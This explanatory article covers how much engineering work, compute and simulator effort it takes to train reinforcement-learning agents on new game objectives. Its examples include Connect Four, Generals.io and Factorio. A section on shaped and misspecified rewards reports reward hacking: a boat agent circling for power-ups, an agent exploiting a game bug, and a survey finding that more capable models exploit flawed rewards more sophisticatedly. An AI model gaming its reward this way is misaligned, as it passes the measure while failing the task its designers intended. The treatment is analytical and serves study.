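# How much work and compute it takes to train an AI system on a new objective: evidence from games

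## What has to be paid for when a system gets a new objective

The objective of an AI system that learns is whatever its makers train it to achieve, such as winning at chess or landing a simulated aircraft. To get a competent system for an objective that nobody has trained for, somebody has to put the goal into a form that a computer can score, write some code, pay for computing, wait for the training to finish, and test the result. Games offer the best evidence of how much work, code, computing and time this takes, because a game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and because researchers who train systems on games often publish their code, the chips they used and how long the training took.

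The work and compute needed to train a system on a new objective matter to forecasters because they affect how quickly AI spreads to new tasks. If training takes a weekend and one graphics card, thousands of groups can do it, AI will reach small and obscure tasks about as fast as people think of them, and the people who stand to lose will get almost no warning. If it takes fifty engineers and a data centre for a year, a few companies will decide which tasks come next, and anyone else who hears about their plans will have a year to react.

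Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed computing power, talent, data, insight and money as the likely main inputs to AI progress and asked whether anyone could measure them. Dafoe also wanted models to predict the time until superhuman performance at a given task and the ratio between the cost of developing a system and the cost of running it. That ratio affects how widely a new system spreads and what sort of organisation is likely to build one. If training a system takes far more computing power than running it, the chips used for training can run thousands of copies as soon as training ends.

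AI Impacts, a group that gathers evidence for AI forecasts, kept its own lists of possible research projects. *Promising research projects* (2018) included a proposal to take one narrow area of AI and work out how much of each year's improvement came from better hardware and how much from better software. An undated companion list, *Possible Empirical Investigations*, added the ratio of spending on hardware to spending on researchers. These proposals mostly concern the progress of a whole field over years, rather than the work and compute one project needs to train a system on a new objective. Still, a forecaster who had separate figures for that work and compute would have a good share of the data these lists called for.

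Companies now buy and sell training tasks for language models, so part of the cost of a new objective has a market price. Early in 2026 Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, questioned 18 people at companies that build or buy these tasks. A task, with the program that grades it, mostly sold for $200 to $2,000. The startup Mechanize estimated that a developer then spends around $2,400 on computing for each task during training.

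### How a system learns Connect Four

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows. Each disc falls to the lowest free cell in its column, and the first player to line up four discs wins. The game is small enough to solve exactly, and in 1988 two people independently showed that the player who moves first can force a win. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) presents a table of the correct outcome (win, draw or loss) for every position that can arise. Computing the table took 47 hours on one processor core and involved no learning. With exact solutions like these, researchers can check a learning system's moves against the correct answers, which they can't do in most games.

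In reinforcement learning, a program starts without the answers and trains a policy, the function that chooses actions, by trial and error to collect more reward. The policy is usually a neural network. The reward is a number that scores what the system did. In Connect Four, it can be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with nothing before the game ends, which researchers call a sparse reward. The games run in a simulator, a program that applies the rules and reports the new position after each move. No separate opponent has to be built, because in self-play the system plays against copies of itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate it does.

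DeepMind developed AlphaZero for Go, chess and shogi, and it is the standard way to do this for board games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) applies it to Connect Four using the following training loop.

1. The network starts with random weights. Given a board, it puts out a probability for each column and an estimate, between −1 and 1, of how the game will end for the player to move.
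2. Before each move the program searches. It tries out continuations in the simulator, favouring moves that have gone well so far, moves that the network rates highly, and moves it has hardly tried. The share of visits that each column receives is usually better advice than the network's own first guess.
3. The program picks a move according to those shares, with some randomness so that the games differ, and plays on to the end.
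4. It stores every position from the game together with the visit shares and the final result.
5. It adjusts the network's weights to shrink the error on the stored positions, and goes back to step 2 with the improved network.

The error in step 5 has two parts. If z is the actual result, v the network's estimate of it, π(a) the share of the search's visits that went to column a, and p(a) the probability the network gave that column, then

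error = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a).

The squared term trains the network to predict who wins, and the sum trains it to imitate the search. Repeating the process improves play because search with a mediocre network plays better than the network alone. The network learns to match the search, and the next search uses this stronger network.

*Training a Connect Four Agent*, the tutorial for the free software package AlphaZero.jl, describes a small run. Its system trained for 15 rounds of one to two hours each, on a desktop computer with a single consumer graphics card. In each round it played 5,000 games against itself and tried 600 continuations before every move. That makes 75,000 games and, at the tutorial's assumed 35 moves a game, about 2.6 million moves and 1.6 billion continuations. The training relied on one report per game of who won.

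The results of self-play games can teach a network that some bad positions are good. Kong and colleagues checked their trained system's self-play games against an exact solver and found 814 positions in which the player to move would lose against correct play. In 117 of them, that player won anyway because its opponent, a copy of the same system, blundered.

The loop produces strong play that still has weaknesses. The system that Kong and colleagues trained, on 14,000 games per run, chose a move that the solver ranked best 78.5% of the time. This test is strict because it counts a slow win as a miss when a faster win was available. AlphaZero.jl's system rarely made an error that planning 14 moves ahead would expose, but it was weaker in openings and long-range strategy. How much work and compute Connect Four takes therefore depends on how well the system should play, since beating a casual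 player takes less than matching the solver. Superhuman play, meaning that a system beats the strongest available humans over enough games to rule out luck, can still fall well short of perfect play.

### Five costs

Training a system on a new objective requires stating the reward, building the simulator, adapting the learning program, running the computation, and debugging and testing.

For Connect Four, the reward and the simulator take very little work to write. The rules fit in a paragraph, and the winner is whoever gets four in a row. The simulator has to be fast, though, because it runs 1.6 billion continuations. Either can take much more work for other objectives, and a goal with no agreed winner may have no obvious reward.

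Adapting the learning program means writing its game-specific code, and sometimes changing much more. In AlphaZero.jl, a user who wants a new game supplies the rules, the training settings, a network with its own settings, and a set of opponents for testing. The search and the update stay as they are. Moving between small board games this way probably takes little work, but moving to a harder game can take more. According to its documentation, OpenSpiel's *AlphaZero*, a version of the method written for illustration, can handle games like Connect Four but is not designed to scale to superhuman chess or Go. A team that started with it and wanted a superhuman chess player would have to rewrite it.

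In *Expediting Self-Play Learning in AlphaZero-Style Game-Playing Agents*, Björnsson, Jónsson and Jónsson identify generating self-play games as the step that takes the most computation, more than updating the network.

Published figures leave out labour more often than any other expense. The 15 to 30 hours given in the AlphaZero.jl tutorial cover only the final run. Before that, the developers trained a first version on guessed settings, tried many combinations of search settings on it, trained a second version, and tried the combinations again. They also say that, as far as they know, none of the many existing Python versions of AlphaZero can learn, on one desktop computer, to beat a simple program that looks two moves ahead. This claim should be treated with some caution because it comes from the developers of a rival package. But it describes a common problem in this work. A learning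 program can run for days without an error message and learn almost nothing, and somebody then has to find out why.

Labour can also reduce the amount of computing needed. An earlier team estimated that its method would need 93 days on a machine with 192 GB of memory to solve Connect Four. Böck found a more compact way to encode the board and solved the game in two days with 128 GB.

### Units, and how they disagree

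Compute is the amount of calculation a project uses. Its basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". In practice, counts of the same training run can differ by a factor of two. Chips often multiply and add in a single instruction, which some measuring tools count as one operation, while Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* follows the chip makers in counting two. A common unit for large runs is the petaflop-day, about 10²⁰ FLOP. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, not the amount of calculation.

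Chip-hours are easier to put a price on. One chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, so the figure means little unless the type of chip is specified. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues convert chip-hours to FLOP by multiplying the training time by the number of chips, the peak speed of each, and the share of that peak the run achieves. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, that share is typically 30 to 50% in large runs on many chips. A hypothetical chip with a peak of 100 trillion FLOP per second, working at 40% of that peak, performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour.

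Wall-clock time is the time from the start of training to its end, however many chips run in parallel. AlphaZero.jl used one graphics card, so its chip-hours equal its wall-clock hours. A thousand cards would finish a round's 5,000 games much faster, but each round needs the network from the previous one, so adding chips cannot eliminate the wait.

A system is more sample-efficient when it needs less experience, measured in moves, frames or games, to reach a given level. Improving sample efficiency can require more computation per game. When AlphaZero.jl's developers doubled the search from 300 continuations a move to 600, each round took more computation, but the system still learned faster.

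The measures can rank two projects in opposite orders. Every number in the table is invented. Both projects use the imaginary chip above and end with equally strong systems.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' time | 1 week | 25 weeks |
| Games played in training | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Chips | 1,000 | 1 |
| Wall-clock time of training | 10 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Chip-hours | 10,000 | 1,000 |
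| Compute | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Computing at $2 a chip-hour | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Labour at $4,000 a week | $4,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $24,000 | $102,000 |

Project B uses a tenth of the compute that Project A does, is a thousand times more sample-efficient, and trains on a single chip. But it costs more than four times as much and takes about seven months, while A takes just over a week. If each game cost a dollar to play because a robot had to move real pieces, A would cost more than $100 million and B about $200,000.

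### Three questions that sound alike

"What did it cost to train a system to play this game?" can mean three things.

The work and compute needed to train a system on a new objective can refer to three things. The first is what the original success took, including the dead ends and the invention of the method, when nobody knew whether it could be done at all. The second is what it takes to repeat that success once the method is public and somebody else has found settings that work. For Connect Four, repetition now takes four typed commands and a day or so of waiting, and for most games it takes less work and compute over time. The third is what it takes to move an existing system to another objective. A team might keep only the learning program and train a new network from random weights, which is training from scratch, or it might also keep the trained network and continue training it for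 the new objective, which is fine-tuning.

People often confuse the work and compute needed for a first success, for repeating it, and for moving to a new objective. Those who estimate the next objective from a famous first success will usually guess too high, because the next team inherits the method. Those who estimate it from a repetition will tend to guess too low, because nobody has yet shown which settings work for a new objective. The resources needed for repetition determine how many groups can reproduce a known capability, and how soon those requirements fall after the first success determines how long everyone else has to react. The spread of AI to tasks that nobody has tried depends mostly on the work and compute needed to move to a new objective.

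Real projects rarely fit neatly into one of the three categories. AlphaZero.jl's Connect Four system trained from scratch, but its developers took their settings from an earlier published series on Connect Four by Oracle and scaled them down to suit a desktop computer. Oracle had used a network about ten times larger and twice as much training data per round. Scaling down the settings took work because they depend on one another. For example, the smaller system trained faster with slightly less exploration.

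## Turning the objective into a reward and a simulator

*Ludax* (Todd, Padula and colleagues, 2025) presents a language of the same name for describing board games. In this language, one line states Connect Four's winning condition, `(if (line "token" 4) (mover win))`, and another declares a draw when the board is full. A training program can compute the reward from these two lines alone. The other lines set out the board, the pieces, the order of turns and the cells where a piece may go. The description is short only because the Ludax compiler, which turns it into a working game, already contains the code for boards, lines of pieces and placements.

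Computing the reward is a small part of what a simulator does. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions that a game program must supply before a search program can use it. These functions apply a move and return the new position, list the legal moves, report whose turn it is and what each player can see, and return the reward. Games with hidden information need one more function, which generates a complete history that fits everything a player has seen so far.

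More complex games have more rules to simulate, but their reward can stay simple. The reward in a Pokémon battle still depends only on who won, but Pokémon Showdown, the program researchers usually use to test battling systems, has more than 100,000 lines of code, compared with 225 for the table-tennis game Pong. Pokémon moves alone have 1,370 different effects. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026) gives these figures and estimates that simulation typically takes 50 to 90% of the wall-clock time of reinforcement learning. A simulator therefore takes work to write and, if it is slow, lengthens every training run.

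### When random play never earns a reward

A policy with random weights plays roughly at random, and reinforcement learning improves it by making the actions that came before a reward more likely. If no game brings a reward, or every game brings the same one, the rewards don't indicate which actions are better. Connect Four doesn't have this problem. Its board has only 42 cells, so even two random players soon finish a game, and one of them usually wins.

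Other tasks are much harder to start learning because random actions rarely earn a reward. Suppose a player must choose the correct one of two doors 20 times in a row and is rewarded only for getting all 20 right. A random policy succeeds about once in a million attempts (2²⁰), and with 30 choices about once in a billion. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses chambers full of traps to collect keys and treasure. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), random actions in this game earn a reward about once in half a million steps.

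One remedy is to start the system closer to the goal. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a method that starts next to the goal, where even a poor policy often succeeds, and moves the start farther away as the policy improves. Researchers call a sequence of tasks ordered from easy to hard a curriculum. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, each training episode starts from a state chosen from a recording of a human completing the task once. Both methods need a simulator that can start from positions the designer picks. A team can add this feature with little work if it writes its own simulator, but may not be able to if it has to use someone else's program.

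Designers can also use human examples. In behaviour cloning, the network learns to predict what a human would do in each position. This can fail badly on its own. *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezuma's Revenge* (2018) reports that cloning near-perfect human play, which scored more than 30,000 points, produced a policy that scored 575. This is probably because a cloned policy that makes a small mistake can end up somewhere the human never went, where it has no example to copy. When the same researchers instead used human data to guide trial and error, their system consistently scored above 27,000.

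### Extra points, and how they go wrong

The other common remedy is a shaped reward, which adds hand-chosen points for intermediate progress, such as taking territory or picking up a key. OpenAI Five, which reached superhuman play at the video game Dota 2, trained on a shaped reward. The designer has to guess which intermediate results lead to the goal, and training pushes the system to collect the points even if the guess is wrong.

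A misspecified reward is given for something other than what the designer wanted. The best-known example comes from a boat-racing game, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The boat sped in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race, yet the training succeeded by the only measure the learning program had, which was the reward. The boat also appears in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. According to the survey, more capable AI models exploit flawed rewards in more sophisticated ways, though the evidence is mixed on whether they do it more often.

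A mathematical trick removes the incentive to go round in circles. The designer chooses a function φ, called a potential, that scores how promising each position looks, and pays the system for changes in it. If a move takes the game from position s to position s′, the shaped reward is

r′ = r + γφ(s′) − φ(s),

where r is the original reward and γ, a number no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. Take γ = 1 and add up the extra terms over a whole game. Each position's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except φ(last position) − φ(first position). If the designer also sets the potential of every finished game to zero, the total bonus is −φ(first position), which no move can change. The policy that was best under the original reward is therefore still the best one. A boat that circled back to its starting position would get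 a net bonus of zero for the lap.

This guarantee applies only to the best possible policy, not to whichever policy a limited amount of training will reach. Someone also still has to know the game well enough to choose a useful potential.

Errors in the rules can mislead training even when the designer has added no extra points. In some runs, the system in *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezuma's Revenge* found an unreported bug in the game that let it score more than 800,000 points, about thirty times its usual result. A similar bug in any simulator could have the same effect, so testing the simulator is part of specifying the objective.

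### Generals.io from start to finish

Generals.io is a browser game in which two players fight over a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each player has a base, called a general, and wins by capturing the other's. Armies grow over time, and they grow faster for a player who holds more land or has captured a castle, which takes 40 to 50 units. Players see only their own cells and the ones next to them, plus a scoreboard with both sides' total land and army. Each turn lasts half a second. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) describe how they trained an agent that beats the best human players.

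The reward is given only at the end of the game, +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. Games that reach 2,048 turns stop with a reward of 0 for both sides. On a full-size map, this reward gives a random policy almost nothing to learn from, because the two generals are at least 17 steps apart and random moves rarely lead an army from one to the other.

Straka and colleagues solved this with a curriculum that gradually increases the distance between the generals. In the first stage the generals are 2–6 steps apart, so even clumsy play often ends in a capture. The distance then rises to 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28 steps. Training moves to the next stage when the current policy wins at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moves at random. This threshold is low, but the curriculum only has to make the policy good enough that games on the full map end in wins and losses,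 after which self-play improves it further.

The policy is a neural network with 15.35 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Its inputs are 38 maps of the board, which show what the player sees now and saw earlier, and the last 512 values of the opponent's land and army totals. For every cell, it outputs probabilities for nine options: pass, or send either half the army or all but one unit in one of four directions. Unlike AlphaZero, it doesn't search ahead. The training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes a move more likely if the game then went better than the network had predicted, and limits how much one update can change the policy.

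Two simple additions made training faster and play stronger. The program trains only on the quarter of moves whose results differed most from the network's prediction, which cuts a round of training from about 20 seconds to 9. For play against humans, the researchers used a running average of the network's weights instead of the latest weights. From the 4,000th round on, the averaged version was stronger at every point they tested, by a margin that corresponds to winning about 59% of games.

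The final run took seven days on four Nvidia H200 data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). That is 672 GPU-hours, or about $2,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. The experiments that compared different settings took another 2,878 GPU-hours, more than four times as much. These figures exclude the researchers' time. The trained agent costs almost nothing to run. It played its online games on a laptop without a dedicated GPU, taking about 32 milliseconds per move. The ratio of development cost to running cost, which Dafoe wanted to predict, is therefore very high for this agent.

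#### The simulator

Judging by its settings, the final run simulated about 40 billion turns, equivalent to some 55 million full-length games. Simulating that many turns is practical only if the simulator is fast. Straka and colleagues rewrote the game in JAX, a library that compiles numerical code for GPUs, so that the games and the network could run on the same chip.

They compared it with their previous simulator, written with the Python library NumPy. On a machine with 64 processor threads, the old simulator reached 8,800 frames per second, where a frame is one game advanced by one turn, and the new one reached 684,000. On one H200 GPU, with 262,144 games running in parallel, the new one reached 42.8 million. Better code therefore made the simulator about 78 times faster, and the GPU made it about 63 times faster again, for a total speed-up of about 4,900-fold.

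Simulating 40 billion turns would take 52 days at 8,800 frames per second and about a quarter of an hour at 42.8 million, excluding the network's computation. Actual training uses fewer parallel games and doesn't reach the peak speed, but simulation still becomes a small part of a seven-day run.

A simulator with a wrong rule would train an agent for a different game, so the researchers checked theirs in three ways. They wrote 145 tests that cover every rule, mostly on small boards where they had worked out the correct result by hand. They also replayed 10,000 ranked online games between people in the simulator and compared the board after every turn with the one the game's own program produced. The owner and army of every cell matched across 3.9 million turns. Finally, the agent, which had trained only in this simulator, played more than a thousand games on the real server, where a serious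 error in the rules would have shown up as bad play.

The comparison with recorded games was possible because Generals.io already had a public archive of games and a program that defines the correct answer. A team with a new objective may have neither. It must then rely on tests it writes, which can only catch mistakes that somebody thought of.

#### The record against humans

From April to June 2026, the agent played on the game's public one-on-one ladder and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games (82.5%), including 110 of 158 against the top humans, those rated 100 or higher. Over a slightly longer period, it beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu, the other top-rated human, 32 to 18.

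Luck cannot explain the result against Mithraaaa. If the agent and shimatetsu were equally strong, the agent would do at least as well as it did about 3% of the time. The researchers also recalculated everyone's ratings from 173,776 ladder games, and the agent came first under every formula they tried. Its lead was less certain. Under the setting that gives most weight to recent games, roughly the last ten, there was a 25% chance that some other player was at least as strong. When the researchers assumed that a player's rating becomes less certain during a break from the game, the chance that the agent was the strongest among players with at least 100 games fell from at least 97.7% to between 65% and 72%. These results justify calling the agent superhuman, though it still lost about a quarter of its games against the best human.

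#### What the earlier agent needed

Two of the three researchers had trained a Generals.io agent a year earlier. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) started from 347,000 recorded human games. They threw out games that were too long, came from older versions of the game, or involved no highly rated player, and kept 16,320. A network trained for three hours to copy the moves in these games could beat mediocre players but was easy to exploit.

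They then improved it through self-play with a shaped reward. Their potential was

φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles,

where each term is the logarithm of the ratio between the player's total and the enemy's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Capturing a castle earns points, and losing it again costs the same number. Without these points, the agent quickly settled on massing its army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. With them, it won 71.9% of its games against the version that had trained without them.

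| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human games used | 16,320 | None |
| Reward | Win or loss, plus points for land, army and castles | Win or loss |
| Training opponents | Its three most recent versions | Its current self |
| Simulator's top speed | 8,800 frames per second (64-thread CPU) | 42.8 million frames per second (one GPU) |
| Final training run | 36 hours on one H100 | 7 days on four H200s |
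| Result on the ladder | Top 25 | First |

The newer agent won 22 of 23 games against the older one and lost the other because of a dropped connection. Its training used about 19 times as many GPU-hours, on a slightly newer chip, and ran far more games per GPU-hour. But the researchers no longer needed to collect and filter human games or set a reward value for castles.

The evidence suggests that shaping saves computing time early in training, though a team with a fast simulator and enough GPUs can do without it. Straka and colleagues trained four smaller agents with a shaped reward and four with the plain one. After about a day on one GPU each, the shaped agents won 75% of games against their plain counterparts. After two days they won 65%, and two of the four pairs were level. The researchers suspect that the gap keeps shrinking with more training, but they did not report a shaped run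 at full scale.

Parts of the project other than the reward also required some knowledge of the game. The developers had to know that the distance between the generals makes the game hard to start learning, and they had to choose 38 input maps that record which castles the network has seen and how long ago it last saw an enemy army. A different game could use the same +1 and −1 rewards, but the curriculum, the inputs and the simulator would need new code.

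### Cheaper ways to get a simulator

Because the simulator takes so much of the work, several groups have tried to make it easier to write. A game-description language does this by reusing parts. To show that descriptions in one such language, Ludax, are good enough for training, Todd and colleagues trained agents on Reversi, in which players trap and flip each other's pieces. They used an AlphaZero-style training script and its settings from PGX, a library of hand-written fast board games. Each run covered about 57 million moves and took roughly three hours on one A100, an older data-centre GPU.

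The agents learned about as well as agents trained on PGX's own version of Reversi. PGX's simulator was faster, but this shortened the whole run by only about 1.5%, because the network's calculations took most of the time. The researchers tested the agents against PGX's reference player rather than strong humans, so three hours is enough to produce a competent Reversi program, but not necessarily a superhuman one.

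Ludax covers two-player board games without hidden information, and leaves out card games and video games. Within that range, a one-page description can be enough to add a new game. If a game needs a mechanic that Ludax lacks, somebody has to program the mechanic once, and every later game can use it.

#### Simulators written by AI

Language models can write simulators in ordinary programming languages, which removes the restriction to board games. In Google DeepMind's *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), a language model turns a game's rules and some sample games into a Python program, which a search program then uses to choose moves. It is hard to know whether the Python program is right. The obvious check is to compare its predictions with the real game over many random moves, but *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) found that a simulator can pass this check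 and still be inadequate for strong play. A rule that hardly ever matters when both sides move at random may decide games between good players. Straka and colleagues' 10,000 human games were a harder test because the people in them were trying to win.

Karten and colleagues had coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, translate existing simulators into faster ones. The researchers wrote the instructions and designed the tests, and the agents wrote all the simulator code. Using the AI model cost from $0.05 for Pong to about $6 for Pokémon battles, though the researchers extrapolated part of the Pokémon figure from logs. The new Pokémon simulator has 55,000 lines of code. In training it handles 15.2 million steps per second, compared with 681 for the original, mostly because it runs tens of thousands of battles in parallel on a GPU.

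Success depended on good tests. When the coding agent was translating a physics simulation of a running robot and could only compare whole runs of the old and new programs, it had not succeeded after 42 attempts, because it could see that the results differed but not which component caused the difference. With separate tests for each component, it finished in five attempts. For the Pokémon simulator, tests of single components caught 68% of the bugs, tests of how components work together caught 24%, and comparisons of whole battles caught the remaining 8%. The researchers also trained policies in one version of each simulator, tried them in the other, and found equivalent results. They note that a stronger policy might still reach situations in which the two versions disagree.

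Their method needs an existing implementation to copy. One Pokémon card game had no training simulator, so they first had to build a 29,000-line reference version in Python from rules they found on the web. At one point during the translation, the coding agent applied the rules of a different card game, but tests caught the mistake.

*PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for smaller games that doesn't need an original game to work from. A person describes a game in a few sentences, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes it as a single file of JavaScript, the language of web pages. A script checks that the game runs and that the same actions always produce the same pictures. The researchers made 24 copies of well-known research games this way, and all of them passed these checks on the first try.

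The script cannot check whether the game is the one the person had in mind, so someone plays it in a browser and tells the language model what to fix. Training ran at about a million steps per second on a machine with four H100 GPUs. In eight of the games, Truong and colleagues compared trained agents with 20 people who had played each game for 100 seconds. An agent reached the human average in six of the eight. PlayTrain's games are two-dimensional and a few hundred lines long, and the researchers say current language models cannot reliably write something the size of a modern console game.

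A researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recreate two commercial card games, Slay the Spire and Balatro, as text-only programs with simplified content (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 was then the most capable model METR had measured. The researcher had expected it to fail, but it produced mostly playable versions of both games, for about $20 and $6 in usage charges. The researcher estimated that the same work would have taken a person two to eight weeks, though some colleagues thought it could be done faster.

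Both versions had many faults. In the Slay the Spire version, some enemies behaved wrongly, many events were missing, and the shop let the player remove two cards where the real game allows one. In the Balatro version, some items did nothing, and the player could buy two vouchers per ante (a stage made up of several rounds) instead of one. It also lacked a whole mechanic because the researcher had forgotten to ask for it. When the researcher returned to the Slay the Spire version in July 2026, they found further problems that had not been obvious during the original two hours of play. METR adds that AI-written work often looks good at first and worse on closer inspection.

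Faults like these matter more in training than in casual play. A person who notices that the shop offers an extra card removal can ignore it, but a policy that trains on millions of games will come to depend on it if it helps to win, and will then play badly in the real game. A team can now produce a first draft of a simulator for a well-documented game in an afternoon for a few dollars. Finding the remaining errors takes more work and requires recorded games, the original program or an expert player.

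### A fast simulator and an unfinished task

In *Factoriax*, Beurskens, Tomilin and Simão (2026) also began with mainly AI-written code that had a test for every feature. When they reviewed it by hand, they found many bugs that the tests and several automated AI scans had missed. Their final simulator is a simplified version of Factorio, a game about building automated factories. A training run of a billion steps takes about eight minutes on one A100, or 84 minutes on a laptop GPU.

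In the Easy Rocket task, an agent has 2,000 steps to build a rocket from 100 hulls and 100 engine units. Making the parts by hand takes too long, so the agent has to build a working factory from mining machines, conveyor belts and assemblers. The shaped reward gives points for 25 achievements, such as placing a mining machine or making a first hull. Each achievement counts only once per game, so the agent cannot collect points by repeating one.

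Beurskens and colleagues trained ten agents for 10 billion steps each, and none ever launched the rocket. The average score levelled off at 17.7 of the 25 achievements. The task is feasible, because a program following a fixed, hand-written plan completed all 25 on each of the 16 maps they tried.

The researchers trace the failure to gaps in the reward. An engine unit needs copper, but the only other machine that uses copper earns no achievement, so the agents had no reason to gather copper and seldom discovered how to make an engine. The agents also earned no achievement for connecting the machines in a working order, and random actions are very unlikely to produce a factory, so they learned to build and place machines but not to connect them into a factory.

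In Generals.io, the designers could make the task easier by changing one number, the distance between the generals. Factories have no equally obvious setting to change. A designer could add points for each connection between machines, though this might reward useless connections, or start training in a factory that the hand-written plan has almost finished and remove a little more of it at each stage. Either would take a person's time, and more computing would not replace that work. The average score stopped rising after 12 minutes of training on the A100, about 1.5 billion steps into a run of 10 billion.

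## Choosing a learning method and counting what must be rewritten

Once a team has a reward and a simulator, it has to choose how the policy will learn. It can search ahead with the exact rules, as AlphaZero does. It can adjust the policy directly after each batch of games, as in the Generals.io work. Or it can have the system learn a model of the game and use that in place of the rules. The methods require different things from the game, and the choice affects how much code has to be rewritten when the game changes.

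### Searching ahead with the exact rules

In AlphaZero's search, described earlier for Connect Four, a formula decides which move to try next. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, use a version that, slightly simplified, gives each move a the score

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of move a so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. P(a) is the probability the network gives the move, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves, and c is about 1.25. The program tries the move with the highest score.

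Suppose the program has made 100 tries. One move has an average of 0.6, a network probability of 50% and 60 tries, so its bonus is about 0.10 and its score is 0.70. Another has an average of 0.5, a network probability of 30% and only 9 tries, so its bonus is 0.375 and its score is 0.875. The program tries the second move next, even though its average is lower.

Each continuation runs until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network estimates who is winning there, and the program adds the estimate to the average of every move on the path. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) suggests that averaging suits neural networks because the networks' errors tend to cancel out. A traditional chess search assumes the best reply at every step, which lets the largest error determine the move.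 AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for the champion program Stockfish, but lost none of their 100 games.

This method needs a simulator that contains the exact rules, can continue from any position, and is fast enough to run the 800 continuations that AlphaZero tried before each move in training.

Tree search is usually the wrong choice when players cannot see the whole position, as in poker or Generals.io, because the search must start from a known position. Some search programs do play such games, but they need the extra function described earlier, which fills in what the player cannot see.

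### Adjusting the policy directly

PPO, the method behind the Generals.io agent, does without search. Its updates depend on each move's advantage, A, which is how much better the game went than the network had predicted. Straka and colleagues write the quantity that training tries to increase as

J = average of min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ).

Here ρ is the move's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that played the games. The clip function replaces any ρ below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε with the nearer limit. A common value of ε is 0.2.

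Suppose the old policy chose a move with probability 0.10 and the move's advantage was 0.5. Raising the probability to 0.12 makes ρ equal to 1.2 and the term equal to 0.6. Raising it to 0.20 would make the unclipped expression 1.0, but the clipped one stays at 0.6, and the formula takes the smaller of the two. Raising the probability past 0.12 therefore doesn't increase the term, so a few lucky games cannot change the policy drastically.

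Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved a probability the wrong way. If the advantage was −0.5 and the probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.20, the clipped expression is −0.6 and the unclipped one is −1.0. The formula takes −1.0, so training still pushes the probability back down at full strength. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the paper that introduced PPO, calls the result a pessimistic bound.

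PPO only requires a simulator that can run the game forward and output what the player sees, so it works in games with hidden information. But it needs a lot of experience, because it learns from games that the current policy has just played and then discards them. The Generals.io run used about 40 billion turns. The need for so much experience rules PPO out for most objectives where collecting it is slow or expensive, such as moving a real robot.

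PPO is also a doubtful choice for games that depend on exact calculation. In 2019, Schrittwieser and colleagues judged that methods that, like PPO, use neither a model nor search were still far behind the best programs in chess and Go.

### Learning a model of the game

MuZero, built by Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, searches much as AlphaZero does but isn't given the rules. Instead, it learns three functions. The first turns what the player sees into a list of numbers, the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third estimates, from a hidden state, which moves are promising and how the game will end. The search chains these functions together where AlphaZero would call the simulator.

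To train them, the program takes a stretch of a stored game, runs the model five moves ahead, and compares its predictions with what happened and with what the search recommended. The hidden state only has to contain whatever helps to predict rewards, results and good moves, so it doesn't have to match the real board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a new record for the average score across 57 Atari video games. Longer searches helped more in Go than in Atari. In Go, the trained system kept getting stronger with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, scores stopped improving at about 100 continuations per move, and the system played well even with only one continuation. The researchers suspect that the learned model was less accurate in Atari. A team whose game resembles Ms. Pac-Man would get much less from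 a long search than a team working on Go.

Dreamer uses a learned model differently, by training its policy on sequences the model predicts. In the third version, DreamerV3, these sequences are about 15 steps long (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). In the real game, the policy acts immediately, without searching. The model learns mostly by reconstructing what the player sees, so it can learn even while rewards are rare.

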